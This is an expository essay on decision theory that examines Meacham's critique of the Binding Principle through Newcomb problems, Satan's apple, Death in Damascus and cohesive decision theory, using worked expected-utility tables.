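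Suppose Gabriel's credence that God picks an odd number is 1/2. He could sort the planets into the sets {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, each with one odd number and two even ones. Given that the number is in any particular one of these sets, his credence that it is odd is 1/3.

Countable additivity would rule out Gabriel's credences but not Gretel's, because she has uncountably many cells. Her credence in each cell is zero, so the usual formula for conditional credence would require dividing by zero. Arntzenius and colleagues object that anyone who replies that she has no credences conditional on a cell must still say what she should believe once she learns where the dart landed.

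### Whether infinite Dutch books show anything

Satan offers Gabriel one bet on each planet. In the bet on planet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks that planet and otherwise receives 1/2^n dollars. Each bet looks favorable to him. If he takes them all, he loses $2 on one bet and wins less than $1 in total on the others.

Many philosophers would call this a Dutch book argument for countable additivity. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that such arguments have any force in infinite cases, since Eve's apple shows that infinitely many favorable deals can add up to an unfavorable package. Bill's bets in St. Petersburg offer another reason, which persuaded Richard Pettigrew. Bill's credences about a fair coin are sensible and countably additive, but he can still be exploited by an infinite package of bets, so this kind of exploitability can hardly be a sign of irrationality.

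Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, replies that Bill's bets work only because their stakes grow without limit. D. A. Freedman considered packages of bets in which the running total stays within a fixed bound and settles toward the final total. No such package can exploit countably additive credences, but for any other credences there is one that can. Gabriel's running total stays between −$2 and $1, so he could have avoided this kind of loss with different credences.

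Lopez-Wild restates the restriction in terms of expected gains. As n grows, the expected gain of the first n bets must approach that of the whole package. That version doesn't count against Gabriel if he calculates with his own credences. He then values the first n bets at nearly $1 for large n, although the whole package is sure to lose more than $1. Freedman's version does count against him. It also weakens the comparison with Eve, whose fortunes drop from almost 1 to −9 only when she takes infinitely many pieces, so "no force" is too strong. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, also rejects credences like Gabriel's, using a rule much weaker than countable additivity.

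None of this shows that Gretel is irrational, because her credences can be countably additive. But she takes only two bets, so Arntzenius and colleagues can't defend her by saying that infinite packages of bets are peculiar. They have to argue from the fact that she can't bind herself.

### Knowing which way one's credence will move

Gretel also violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires a person's credence in a proposition to equal her expectation of her future credence in it. Her credence in R is 1/3, and she is certain that it will soon be 2/3. Philosophers already recognized exceptions for people who expect to forget things or become irrational, but Gretel merely expects to conditionalize on what she learns. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst 2024) reports that critics object to Dutch book arguments for Reflection because the arguments assume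 a person is certain what her own credences are. Gretel can be certain of hers, so this objection doesn't explain her violation.

Gabriel can even choose what to believe. If he wants credence 1/5 that the chosen planet's number is odd, he can sort the planets into sets of five with one odd-numbered planet each and ask God which set contains the chosen one. He could get any other fraction between 0 and 1 in a similar way. A ticket holder can't choose her beliefs like this, but she can choose her preference by choosing which ticket to ask about. She will want to swap her ticket if she asks what it is worth, and to keep it if she asks about the other one.

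Arntzenius and colleagues admit that this is a drawback of their view, but they accept it so that decision theory can apply to people like Gretel, who are uncertain over a continuous range of outcomes. Arntzenius later made this drawback look more serious by defending "Piaf's maxim", according to which a rational person can't foresee that she will regret a decision (2008, cited by Russell and Isaacs). Gretel can foresee that she will regret her first bet, because it will be worth −4/3 of a dollar to her once she learns the cell.

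### Two people with the same aim

The ticket game works without amnesia if two friends play it together and split their net gains equally. The officials put them in separate rooms. They tell one friend what A is worth and offer her the first swap, and they tell the other what B is worth and offer him the second. Each expects paying to benefit the pair. Both pay, and together they lose two cents, even though they want the same thing.

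Hansel and Gretel do worse. They are lost in a forest, and a drunken mathematician, Sir Pinski, will tell them the way out once they make money together on a pair of bets. His dartboard is almost entirely black along every vertical line and almost entirely white along every horizontal one. Wacław Sierpiński proved that such a coloring is possible, given the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, two assumptions from set theory. After each throw, Sir Pinski tells Hansel how much of the dart's vertical line is white, and tells Gretel the same about its horizontal line. Hansel then bets on black and Gretel on white, each standing to win $1 or lose $2. Exactly one of them is right on each throw, so together they lose $1. Each could instead take the other side of the bet, which wins $2 or loses $1. If they could bind themselves to bet on the same color, they would make $3 between them as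 soon as the dart landed on it.

Talking doesn't help the two friends either, as long as they can't reveal what their tickets are worth. They can agree that there is no point in both paying, but each would most like to be the only one who pays. Each would next prefer that neither pays, then that both pay, and last that only the other pays. If they are causal decision theorists who don't value keeping a promise for its own sake, each will pay even after promising the other to stick. Arntzenius and colleagues add that repeating the game would make no difference.

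## Deciding whether the inability to bind excuses a decision rule

Eve, the ticket player and Gretel all lose because they can't hold themselves to a plan. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that these people are perfectly rational and merely lack a useful ability. Meacham asks what this would imply about the decision rule they follow. His answer is the Binding Principle, that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision rule if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

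The 2004 paper suggests the principle without stating it. When Meacham circulated his draft in May 2009, one of the three philosophers had confirmed in correspondence that he held this view, speaking only for himself. The published version reports that all three confirmed it.

Adam Elga, one of the three, also noticed that the principle needs a restriction. A rule could require people to maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimize it if they can't. Its advice would be terrible only for people who can't bind themselves, so the unrestricted principle would excuse it. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose prescriptions depend only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts. These don't determine whether she can bind herself, so such a rule can't give people worse advice merely because they can't bind themselves. Evidential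 and causal decision theory both have this form.

### Extra options or extra willpower

Being able to bind oneself could mean having an extra option, as Ulysses does with his ropes. It could also mean having no extra option but enough willpower to carry out whatever one plans.

Arntzenius and colleagues claim that people who follow standard decision theory do better if they can bind themselves. Meacham points out that this is true only if binding is an extra option. Suppose Eve has perfect willpower and always obeys standard decision theory. If she plans to do what the theory recommends at each offer, she takes every piece of the apple, as she would without willpower. If she plans to stop after a million pieces and does so, she refuses a piece that the theory tells her to take, so she doesn't always obey it. So willpower doesn't help someone who always obeys the theory.

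One could describe a strong-willed person as having an extra option, to settle now what she will do later. Meacham allows this description, but it treats willpower as the kind of binding available to Ulysses.

His formal definition starts from a decision problem, which consists of an agent's current credences, her current utilities and the acts available to her. A comprehensive strategy assigns one of the available acts to every decision problem. We form the binding closure of a decision tree by adding a binding act for each comprehensive strategy at every choice point. Each binding act leads straight to the outcome that the agent would have reached by following that strategy from there. An agent can bind herself if her tree is the binding closure of some tree.

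In the coffee break example, the woman has two options at each of two choice points, so the closure adds four relevantly different binding acts at the start, one for each combination. Two of them have her skip the show, which is worth 6. A third has her watch both episodes, which is worth 0, and the last has her watch one and stop, which is worth 10. In the original tree, a sophisticated chooser skips the show and gets 6. In the binding closure, she can get 10 by binding herself at the start, without reaching the choice at which she would have watched the second episode.

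Binding can also leave some choices open. A partial strategy covers only some decision problems, and binding oneself to it removes the acts that conflict with it from the rest of the tree. The program that cuts off the stream works this way, apart from its price, because it leaves her free to watch one episode or none.

### Transparent boxes

The principle bears on an old dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists. Both sides expect one-boxers to end up far richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper expressed the resulting challenge to causal decision theorists as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

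Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, so it's no surprise that irrational people get rich. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because, although it shows that causal decision theory is consistent, evidential decision theorists will deny that an act can be irrational if it is predictably rewarded in advance. Greene (2018) adds in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the answer misdescribes the game, since the predictor pays people for predicted one-boxing, whether or not they are rational.

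A more ambitious answer is to find cases in which evidential decision theorists also predictably end up poor. Gibbard and Harper gave one in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor still puts a million in the first box if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, but the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The game excludes anyone whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible, such as a person who would take only the first box if it were empty and both boxes if it were full.

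Once an evidential decision theorist has seen what is in the boxes, her choice gives her no further evidence about it. She takes both boxes whatever she sees, because that gets her an extra $1,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty, so she ends up with $1,000, like the causal decision theorist. People who would take only the first box no matter what they saw usually find a million in it. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, calls these people "insane" and concludes that their wealth hardly shows they are more rational than the others.

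If the evidential decision theorist can bind herself before she looks, binding herself to take one box is strong evidence that the box contains a million, so she does it and gets rich. She ends up poor only if she can't bind herself, and according to the Binding Principle, this doesn't count against her theory.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a case in which she would even pay for a crude substitute for binding herself. The box that may contain the million is opaque again, but the experimenters will reveal its contents unless she pays them $1. The predictor reliably predicts both whether she will pay and which boxes she will take. She knows that she will take both boxes if she learns the contents, so in that case she expects to learn that there is no million. If she stays ignorant, she will take one box and expects to find a million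 in it, so she pays. She would rather keep the dollar and commit her later self to one box, but she has no such option. The diagnosis of 2004 therefore fits her own view, since before she looks she regards her later freedom as the obstacle.

### Ten games between the Yankees and the Red Sox

In the transparent game, followers of both theories end up equally poor. Arntzenius also describes bets on which causal decision theorists do better than evidential ones, and Meacham turns them into a series of ten games. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game, and the agent must bet on one of the teams.

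| | Yankees win (chance 0.9) | Red Sox win (chance 0.1) | Expected gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = $0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −$0.70 |

Someone who always bets on the Yankees can expect nine wins and one loss, for a total of 9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = $7. Someone who always bets on the Red Sox can expect one win and nine losses, for a total of 1 × $2 − 9 × $1 = −$7.

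Before each bet, however, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. If an evidential decision theorist hears that she will win, she bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays $1. If she hears that she will lose, she also bets on the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 and a losing bet on the Yankees costs $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox in all ten games and expects to lose $7.

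The causal decision theorist ignores the announcement, because it has no influence on the game. He stays 90% confident in the Yankees, bets on them every time and expects to win $7. Arntzenius assumes here that the bettor has no credences about which bet he will place. Otherwise he could infer the winner from the announcement. If he were sure he would bet on the Yankees and then heard that he would lose, he could infer that the Red Sox will win, and he would want to switch.

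The $14 gap disappears if an evidential decision theorist can bind herself before any announcement. At that point she calculates, like everyone else, that betting on the Yankees has an expected gain of 70 cents per game, so she commits to betting on them whatever she hears, and she too expects to win $7. The Binding Principle therefore implies that her losses when she can't bind herself don't count against evidential decision theory.

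Evidential decision theorists may not need this excuse. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, argue that the example is subtly incoherent and averages returns over the wrong population of acts. It does matter which bets we average over. Among bets the predictor has announced as winners, those on the Red Sox earn twice as much as those on the Yankees, and among announced losers they lose half as much. Red Sox bettors do worse overall only because they hear nine losses announced for every win, while Yankees bettors hear nine wins for every loss.

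### A prediction before the agent's birth

Binding can also make a causal decision theorist rich in Newcomb's problem if she binds herself early enough to influence the prediction. She needn't have heard of the predictor, because a comprehensive strategy covers every decision problem. In principle, she could bind herself to a suitable one in childhood. Meacham therefore imagines that the predictor makes the prediction before the causal decision theorist is born. Nothing she does can then influence it, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000 even if she can bind herself.

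| | Evidential, can't bind | Evidential, can bind | Causal, can't bind | Causal, can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, with time to bind before the prediction | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ten games | −$7 | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| Opaque box, prediction before birth | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If we count only the results for people who can bind themselves, evidential decision theorists never do worse than causal ones, and in the last case they do far better. Anyone who accepts the Binding Principle therefore can't use the best replies when asked why causal decision theorists aren't rich. This is awkward for Arntzenius in particular, since he relied on such replies in 2008, four years after the paper that suggests the principle.

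Meacham considers an attempt to show that evidential decision theorists can also end up poor. Suppose the agent's initial credences already encode what is in the boxes. An evidential decision theorist would then take both boxes even if she could bind herself from the beginning, and she would end up poor. He replies that ending up poor counts only against people who expect to be richer if they choose one way and yet choose the other. This agent never expects to gain by taking one box. One could object that the predictor uses a chance process that is right 99.9% of the time, so one-boxers do better on average. But if she doesn't know this, the argument merely relies on her ignorance. If she does know it, her credences don't match what she takes the chances to be, so it's no surprise that she does badly.

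Greene objects to the case itself. A decision theory can't influence a prediction made before anyone who could adopt the theory for this choice existed, so the case tests whatever produces such agents, not their rationality. Causal decision theorists can welcome this objection, but evidential decision theorists have less reason to accept it, because they never thought an act had to influence the prediction to be worth choosing.

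### Whether a rule recommends itself

The Binding Principle would also protect both theories from a criticism that doesn't depend on comparing them. In 1982 Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision rule for a whole series of problems is itself a decision problem, so we can use a rule to decide which rule to adopt. Meacham makes this precise with comprehensive strategies. Given a standpoint (a set of credences and utilities), a rule ranks some strategies as best. The rule is self-recommending from that standpoint if the strategies that describe its followers' behavior are among those it ranks best.

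We shouldn't expect any rule to do this from every standpoint. Besides people who expect to forget something, Meacham sets aside people who expect their utilities to change. Someone who values only happiness, but foresees that she will later value only money, has good reason to want her later self to follow a different rule. He also sets aside people who suspect that they won't stick to the rule. His example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes she would start drinking there. According to evidential decision theory, she should stay home. But the strategy of going and not drinking has a higher expected utility, because we evaluate a strategy by assuming that the agent would follow it.

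Meacham considers only the standpoints of people who expect to update by conditionalization, keep their utilities and almost certainly follow the rule. Evidential and causal decision theory both still fail. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an evidential decision theorist expects about a million from a strategy of taking one box whatever she sees, and about a thousand from the strategy she will actually follow. In Satan's apple, a causal decision theorist does much better by taking only the first 100 pieces than by taking them all.

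If agents can bind themselves, the conflict disappears in both cases because the binding closure contains an act for every strategy. Someone who maximizes expected utility at the start will choose the act that binds her to a strategy she ranks highest, or close to highest if there is no best one. Almost any rule of this kind will therefore endorse what its followers do. The Binding Principle makes Skyrms's test too easy to distinguish good rules from bad ones, so it doesn't show that evidential and causal decision theory do well on the test.

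### Dithering in Damascus

Causal decision theory faces a further difficulty in Gibbard and Harper's "Death in Damascus". A man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. Death has already written one of the cities in an appointment book, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be. The man will die if and only if he is in that city. If he decides on Aleppo, he has strong evidence that Death will be there, so Damascus looks better. If he decides on Damascus, Aleppo looks better. Decision theorists call this instability. Evidential decision theory avoids it because it assesses each city on the supposition that he goes there, and the two prospects are equally bad.

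Gibbard and Harper reply that the situation is strange and that causal decision theory merely reflects its strangeness. Meacham doesn't find the instability very troubling in this version either, since the man will still go to one city or the other. But he describes a variant by Reed Richter in which the instability affects what the man does. The man is halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, and decides at each step which way to go. He is hungry, thirsty and tired. Nightfall is five hours away. If he is still in the desert then, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city.

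As he walks toward Aleppo, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Death will be there, so he turns back. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. Meacham adds that the man may stumble in a random direction after every step, so being nearer to Aleppo makes it likelier that he will finish there. Without this detail, a few steps toward Aleppo might not be evidence of anything if he knows that he will turn around. He dithers for about four hours, until he has only enough time left to reach the nearer city. He could have foreseen this and spent those hours in a tavern instead.

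If he could bind himself, he would commit to one of the cities and walk straight there. He would still doubt his choice, since committing to Aleppo is evidence that Death will be there, but he could no longer act on his doubts. The Binding Principle therefore excuses causal decision theory for the four wasted hours.

### The analogy with mixed acts

Meacham rejects the principle because he thinks it fails for the same reason as an older defense of causal decision theory. William Harper noted in 1986 that instability tends to disappear if mixed acts are available. A mixed act leaves the choice to chance, for instance by tossing a coin to decide between Aleppo and Damascus. If the coin is fair and Death can't predict how it lands, the man has a 50% chance of surviving, and he can't improve on that by choosing a city himself.

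People probably don't always have a suitable chance device. One could restrict decision theory to people who do, but then it would offer no guidance to the rest of us. A defender of causal decision theory could instead adopt what Meacham calls the Mixed Acts Principle, on which a counterintuitive result is no reason to reject a rule if it arises only for agents without mixed acts.

Meacham replies that adding mixed acts produces a different decision problem. The man originally had two options, and now he has infinitely many, one for each way of dividing the probability between the cities. His prospects are different too, because Death could predict his choice almost perfectly but can't predict the coin. Mixed acts would be useful to him, but so would omniscience, and nobody thinks we may ignore a rule's bad results for people who aren't omniscient.

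Arntzenius tentatively uses mixed decisions to deal with instability, though he isn't completely happy about it. He avoids the need for a coin by treating a mixed decision as a person's credences about her own acts once she has finished deliberating. But on this view decision theory no longer evaluates acts, so it can't determine which way the man in the desert should walk.

Meacham makes the same objection to the Binding Principle, arguing that a tree with binding acts is a different tree, and that Eve's success in it wouldn't make her expulsion from the original one any less troubling. Greene agrees that these are different decision problems, since the available acts partly define a problem. Greene also rejects Arntzenius and colleagues' claim that agents like Eve are "punished" for their inability to bind themselves. Satan's condition for expelling her is that she takes infinitely many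 pieces, which doesn't involve binding, just as the predictor's condition for paying out doesn't involve irrationality.

Meacham suspects that the principle gets its appeal from a weaker claim, that a bad result doesn't count against any particular decision rule if no rule can avoid it without binding. He accepts this claim as an instance of "ought implies can", but it protects standard decision theory only if no rule avoids these results, and some rules do. Evidential decision theory avoids the dithering, and cohesive decision theory, which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do, permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and McClennen have proposed other rules that would help her.

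The comparison with mixed acts may even be too favorable to the Binding Principle. A coin gives the man in Death's book a chance of survival that he couldn't have had by choosing a city himself. A binding act, by definition, leads only to an outcome that the agent could also have reached by making the right choices one at a time. The man without a coin therefore has a better claim than Eve to the excuse that nothing better was possible.

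### What the defenders of 2004 can still say

Arntzenius and colleagues would dispute that last comparison. In their view, Eve never gets to choose among series of choices. She faces one piece at a time, and if each of her choices is rational, she is "beyond rational reproach". Their best defense is that any rule that saved her would at some point have to permit her to refuse a piece that she wants, even when she is certain that taking it won't cause her to take any others. Similarly, with transparent boxes, a rule that made people rich would have to require them to leave behind $1,000 that they can see, although taking it would cost them nothing. They can then argue that no acceptable rule avoids these losses without binding, and so appeal again to the weaker "ought implies can" claim.

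This argument is stronger than the Binding Principle because it concerns the problems people actually face, not those they would face with more options. But it assumes that a rule is unacceptable if it permits such refusals, which the two sides dispute. We can remove the loss by adding binding acts and keeping the rule, or by changing the rule and keeping the options, so neither comparison by itself shows whether the rule or the lack of binding is at fault.

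The defenders could also admit that the losses count against standard decision theory and argue that its rivals have worse faults. Meacham allows that standard decision theory may still be the most plausible theory overall, and he acknowledges that his own proposal has counterintuitive results, such as sending the alcoholic to the bar. Alternatively, the defenders could accept the losses without trying to excuse them. As Greene points out, someone who cares only about what each act brings about has no puzzle to solve and should grant that rational agents can fare badly. Greene suspects that Arntzenius and colleagues are somewhat inclined to judge a theory by how its followers fare, or they wouldn't have looked for something else to blame.

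Eve's losses are easier to accept than those of the man in the desert, because each choice that leads to her expulsion gets her a little more apple. He gains nothing by turning around, and doing so gives him a reason to turn around again.

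## Working out what cohesive decision theory recommends

If the man in the desert followed cohesive decision theory, he would reach a tavern within the hour, because walking straight to either city is a better plan from the outset than any plan on which he turns around. Meacham needs the theory mainly as a counterexample to the claim that every rule leads people to disaster when they can't bind themselves. He also thinks it is interesting in its own right, but he discusses this only in footnote 34. Readers have to work out most of the theory's recommendations from a formula and a one-sentence rule.

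### The procedure

The rule is that an agent should perform the act that a best comprehensive strategy assigns to her present decision problem. Applying it takes five steps:

1. List the decision problems that may arise. Learning something new usually puts the agent in a different one.
2. List the comprehensive strategies for dealing with them.
3. Calculate the cohesive expected utility of each strategy.
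4. Pick a strategy that scores at least as high as any other.
5. Perform the act that this strategy assigns to the problem the agent now faces.

The formula for the third step is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where the sum again runs over all possible worlds w. CS is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a particular comprehensive strategy. The term iu(w) is her initial utility for the world, and ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in that world on the supposition that she follows the strategy. The colon is the same placeholder as in the formula for ordinary expected utility, so the theory has a causal and an evidential version. Philosophers can also disagree about whose credences count as "initial", but in the games below it is enough to imagine someone who knows the rules and hasn't yet observed anything.

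Nobody could write down a comprehensive strategy, since it covers every problem a person could ever face. Meacham doesn't expect anyone to, because he thinks decision theory is about which acts people ought to perform, not how they ought to reason. In practice, we can compare strategies that differ only on the problems at hand, as long as what the agent does elsewhere makes no difference to those problems. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, explains that a choice that settles everything a person will ever do is what decision theorists call a "grand world" decision, and that a good theory's verdicts on smaller decisions agree with its verdict on the grand world one.

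### How current evidence enters

What the agent has learned can affect what the theory recommends, even though her current credences don't appear in the formula. Those credences are part of her decision problem, and a strategy can assign different acts to different problems.

Suppose someone has rolled a fair die. The agent will learn whether the number is even, and she may then take a bet that wins her $3 if the number is six and costs her $1 otherwise. She has four strategies.

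| Strategy | Cohesive expected utility |
|---|---|
| Bet whatever she learns | 1/6 × 3 − 5/6 × 1 = −1/3 |
| Bet only if the number is even | 1/6 × 3 − 2/6 × 1 = 1/6 |
| Bet only if the number is odd | −3/6 × 1 = −1/2 |
| Never bet | 0 |

The best strategy is to bet only if the number is even. So if she learns that the number is even, she should bet, even though her initial credences make the bet look unfavorable.

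Standard decision theory recommends the same choice. Once she knows that the number is even, her credence in a six is 1/3, and the bet has an expected gain of 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3. The two theories agree here because her strategy can't affect whether the number is even. The strategy's score is therefore half the expected gain of what she does after learning "even" plus half the expected gain of what she does after learning "odd". She gets the highest total by doing the best she can in each case separately, which is what standard decision theory requires. The theories can recommend different choices when her response to an observation affects how likely she is to make that observation.

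### Transparent boxes with a 99% accurate predictor

This happens in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent sees whether the first box contains the million before she chooses. What she should do depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, and puts the million in the first box if and only if the forecast is that she would leave the $1,000 behind. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the same condition. Suppose the forecast has a 99% chance of being right, whatever the agent's strategy.

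The agent may find the first box full or empty, and in either case she can take that box alone or take both, so she has four strategies. The table shows her initial probability that the box will be full if she follows each one. These probabilities are the same on the causal and evidential versions of the theory, as long as the initial standpoint comes before the prediction.

| If the first box is full | If it is empty | Chance that it is full | Cohesive expected utility |
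|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 0.99 | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | 0.99 | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 |
| Both boxes | One box | 0.01 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,010 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 0.01 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |

The best strategy is to take only the million-dollar box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. It beats always taking one box by $10 on average, because the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty one time in a hundred, and the agent then collects the $1,000. If she sees the million, she should leave the $1,000, even though she can see it too.

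She can agree with standard decision theorists that taking both boxes would now get her $1,000 more. Her strategy covers this situation, since it has a separate instruction for when the box is full. But following that instruction also raises the chance of finding the box full from 1% to 99%, and the formula includes this effect. With these prizes, the same strategy is best whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

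Yudkowsky and Soares accept the verdict and remark that 99 out of 100 people who would give in to the temptation see an empty box. Meacham is less comfortable with it and lists it among the theory's counterintuitive consequences.

In Meacham's own version, which he adapts from Gibbard and Harper, the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do. His game therefore excludes people who would take both boxes if the first were full and only the first if it were empty, because any forecast about them would be wrong. If the predictor forecast that they would take one box, they would find the first box full and take both. If it forecast that they would take both, they would find the first box empty and take only that one. Someone who would take only the first box if it were full and both if it were empty would make either forecast come true. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and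 leaves the first box empty, so this person takes both and gets $1,000.

Always taking one box is then the best strategy, with a score of 990,000 against 11,000 for always taking both. An agent who sees an empty box should therefore take only that box and get nothing. The right choice is the same in both versions when the box is full, but differs when it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition also doesn't require excluding anyone. Their predictor forecasts only how the agent would respond to a full box, so nothing she does with an empty one can prove the forecast wrong.

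### Whether Eve may still take every piece

In Satan's Apple, the fourth step of the procedure fails because no strategy is best. Meacham's rule for cases without a best act solves this problem if we extend it to strategies. Eve may then act on any strategy whose score is close enough to 1.

Suppose that "close enough" means within a millionth of a unit. Every strategy that is close enough includes the first 19 pieces, because missing even the smallest of these would leave her short by 1/2^19, or almost two millionths. Each later piece is in some of these strategies but not in others. She may stop after 20 pieces, after 21 or after a million.

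In footnote 33, Meacham points out that the theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. Suppose she has taken 20 pieces and Satan offers her the next. Taking exactly 21 pieces is a good enough strategy, which involves accepting the offer. When he offers her piece 22, taking exactly 22 pieces is also good enough, and so on for every later piece. She can therefore take the whole apple and lose the Garden without ever doing anything the theory forbids, even though the strategy of taking every piece is far from good enough.

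This doesn't matter for Meacham's counterexample, since he only needs a rule that doesn't require Eve to take every piece. But anyone who adopts the theory because it is supposed to keep people like Eve out of trouble will want it to require them to stop, not only permit it.

We can't solve the problem by removing the tolerance. Rubio reports a principle from earlier work on the puzzle that forbids an act if some alternative belongs to a better strategy than any that includes the act. This reasonable-sounding principle forbids Eve to refuse any piece. If she refuses piece 30, for example, then whatever else she does, she will end up with less than 1 − 1/2^30, the amount she would have had by taking exactly the first 30 pieces. The theory allows Eve to stop only because it tolerates very small losses, and this tolerance also allows her to put off stopping forever.

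The problem also arises with finitely many choices. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden about someone who can't decide between a safari and a scuba diving holiday. She prefers neither, but she doesn't consider them equally good, since adding $50 to one wouldn't make her prefer it. The tickets for each holiday are in a separate box. On Monday she must put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday she may take one box and its contents. Putting the money in the safari box seems permissible. On Tuesday she still has no preference between a safari with $50 and scuba diving without it, so taking the scuba box seems permissible too. But then she goes diving without the money, when she could have gone diving with it. Bradley considers this irrational and concludes that an option can be impermissible even if the person choosing prefers no other option to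 it.

Meacham's theory assigns a number to every outcome, which rules out incomparable holidays, but we can make a similar case with equally good ones. Let each holiday be worth 10 and the money 1. One best strategy, which scores 11, is to put the money in the scuba box and then take that box. Because the strategy is comprehensive, it also specifies what she does on Tuesday if the money is in the safari box. She won't face that problem if she follows the strategy, so it scores 11 whatever it specifies there, including "take the scuba box".

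Now suppose she has put the money in the safari box, as another best strategy prescribes. If we apply Meacham's rule literally, she may take the scuba box and leave the money behind, because a best strategy assigns that act to her present problem. Standard decision theory forbids this, since on Tuesday the safari box is worth 11 to her and the scuba box only 10. So in this simple case, the rule as he states it is more permissive than standard decision theory, which it is meant to improve on.

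The obvious repair, considering only strategies that agree with what the agent has already done, works in the safari case but not in Eve's. Once the money is in the safari box, the best of these strategies involve taking that box. But however many pieces Eve has taken, the strategy of taking exactly one more agrees with all of her past choices and is still good enough.

To make Eve stop, we would have to hold her to a single strategy. The rule could select one, such as the good enough strategy that has her take the fewest pieces, which would require her to stop after 20. That choice is arbitrary, but so is a tolerance of a millionth. Or Eve could select one herself. Meacham notes that on the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, Eve can be obliged to stop if she has planned or committed herself to stopping at a particular point. His own theory is supposed to work without any such commitment.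 Bradley also reports that Elga considers it a drawback of planning if a plan can change what someone may do on Tuesday when her preferences and her decision are the same as they would have been without the plan.

One could also require only that Eve's choices together fit some good enough strategy. She would violate this requirement by taking every piece, but we couldn't point to any piece that she should have refused. Arntzenius and colleagues reject norms like this, which apply to a whole series of choices but not to any single choice in it. They would probably say that Meacham can keep Eve in the Garden only by adopting such a norm or by letting her bind herself. The first suggestion, building a stopping point into the rule, avoids this dilemma, but then Eve has to refuse piece 21 just because 20 happened to be the rule's stopping point.

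### The alcoholic at the bar

The theory has a different problem with people who won't follow its advice. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who expects to start drinking if she goes to the bar. Suppose going and staying sober is worth 10 to her, staying home 0, and going and drinking −100, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that she would drink if she went. According to standard decision theory, going has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−100) = −78, so she should stay home.

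Cohesive decision theory compares the results of following each strategy. Going and not drinking scores 10, staying home scores 0, and going and drinking scores −100. The best strategy is to go and not drink, and its first step is to go to the bar. The theory therefore recommends going, even though she will probably drink once she is there, which is the worst of the three outcomes.

The 80% doesn't appear in this calculation because each score assumes that she follows the strategy being scored. Standard decision theory would recommend going to the bar only if her chance of giving in were below 1 in 11, whereas cohesive decision theory recommends it even if that chance is 99%. The naive chooser in the coffee break makes the same mistake when she starts the first episode without considering that she will probably watch the second.

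A defender could reply that the theory also tells the alcoholic not to drink, so it is her own fault if she ends up drunk. That is true, but she is at home deciding whether to go out, and going out without following the rest of the plan can be worse than staying home. The reply also fits badly with Meacham's complaint that a decision theory for people with chance devices would leave the rest of us without guidance. By the same reasoning, a theory shouldn't give good advice only to people who are sure to follow it.

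Meacham says that his theory doesn't require people to have willpower, plans or foresight, and that it demands no more of them than standard decision theory does. This is right in the sense that the theory has a verdict for the alcoholic as well as for anyone else, but she needs willpower to benefit from that verdict. He acknowledges that the verdict is counterintuitive. This counts against the theory by his own standard, since he thinks we are justified in accepting a version of it to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

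One way to get a better verdict is to treat her drinking as something that might happen to her rather than something she would choose. Meacham treats the random stumbles of the man in the desert this way. If refusing a drink isn't an act available to her at the bar, no strategy can include it. The strategy of going to the bar then scores −78, and she should stay home.

The theory's advice to an alcoholic deciding whether to go to a bar depends on whether she is able to refuse a drink or would merely be lucky not to have one. Rubio suggests as a first approximation that an option is available if it is within a person's power to bring about, but adds that decision theorists lack a general account of availability and badly need one. An alcoholic with an 80% chance of giving in is a hard case for any such account. If she can refuse, the theory recommends going to the bar, but if she can't, it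 is hard to see why she has a 20% chance of staying sober.

### Dependence on the past

Meacham says that a decision rule has the standard form if, like evidential and causal decision theory, it depends only on an agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts. Cohesive decision theory, as stated here, doesn't have this form, because the best strategy depends on the agent's initial credences and utilities. Two people could therefore face the same decision problem and be required to do different things.

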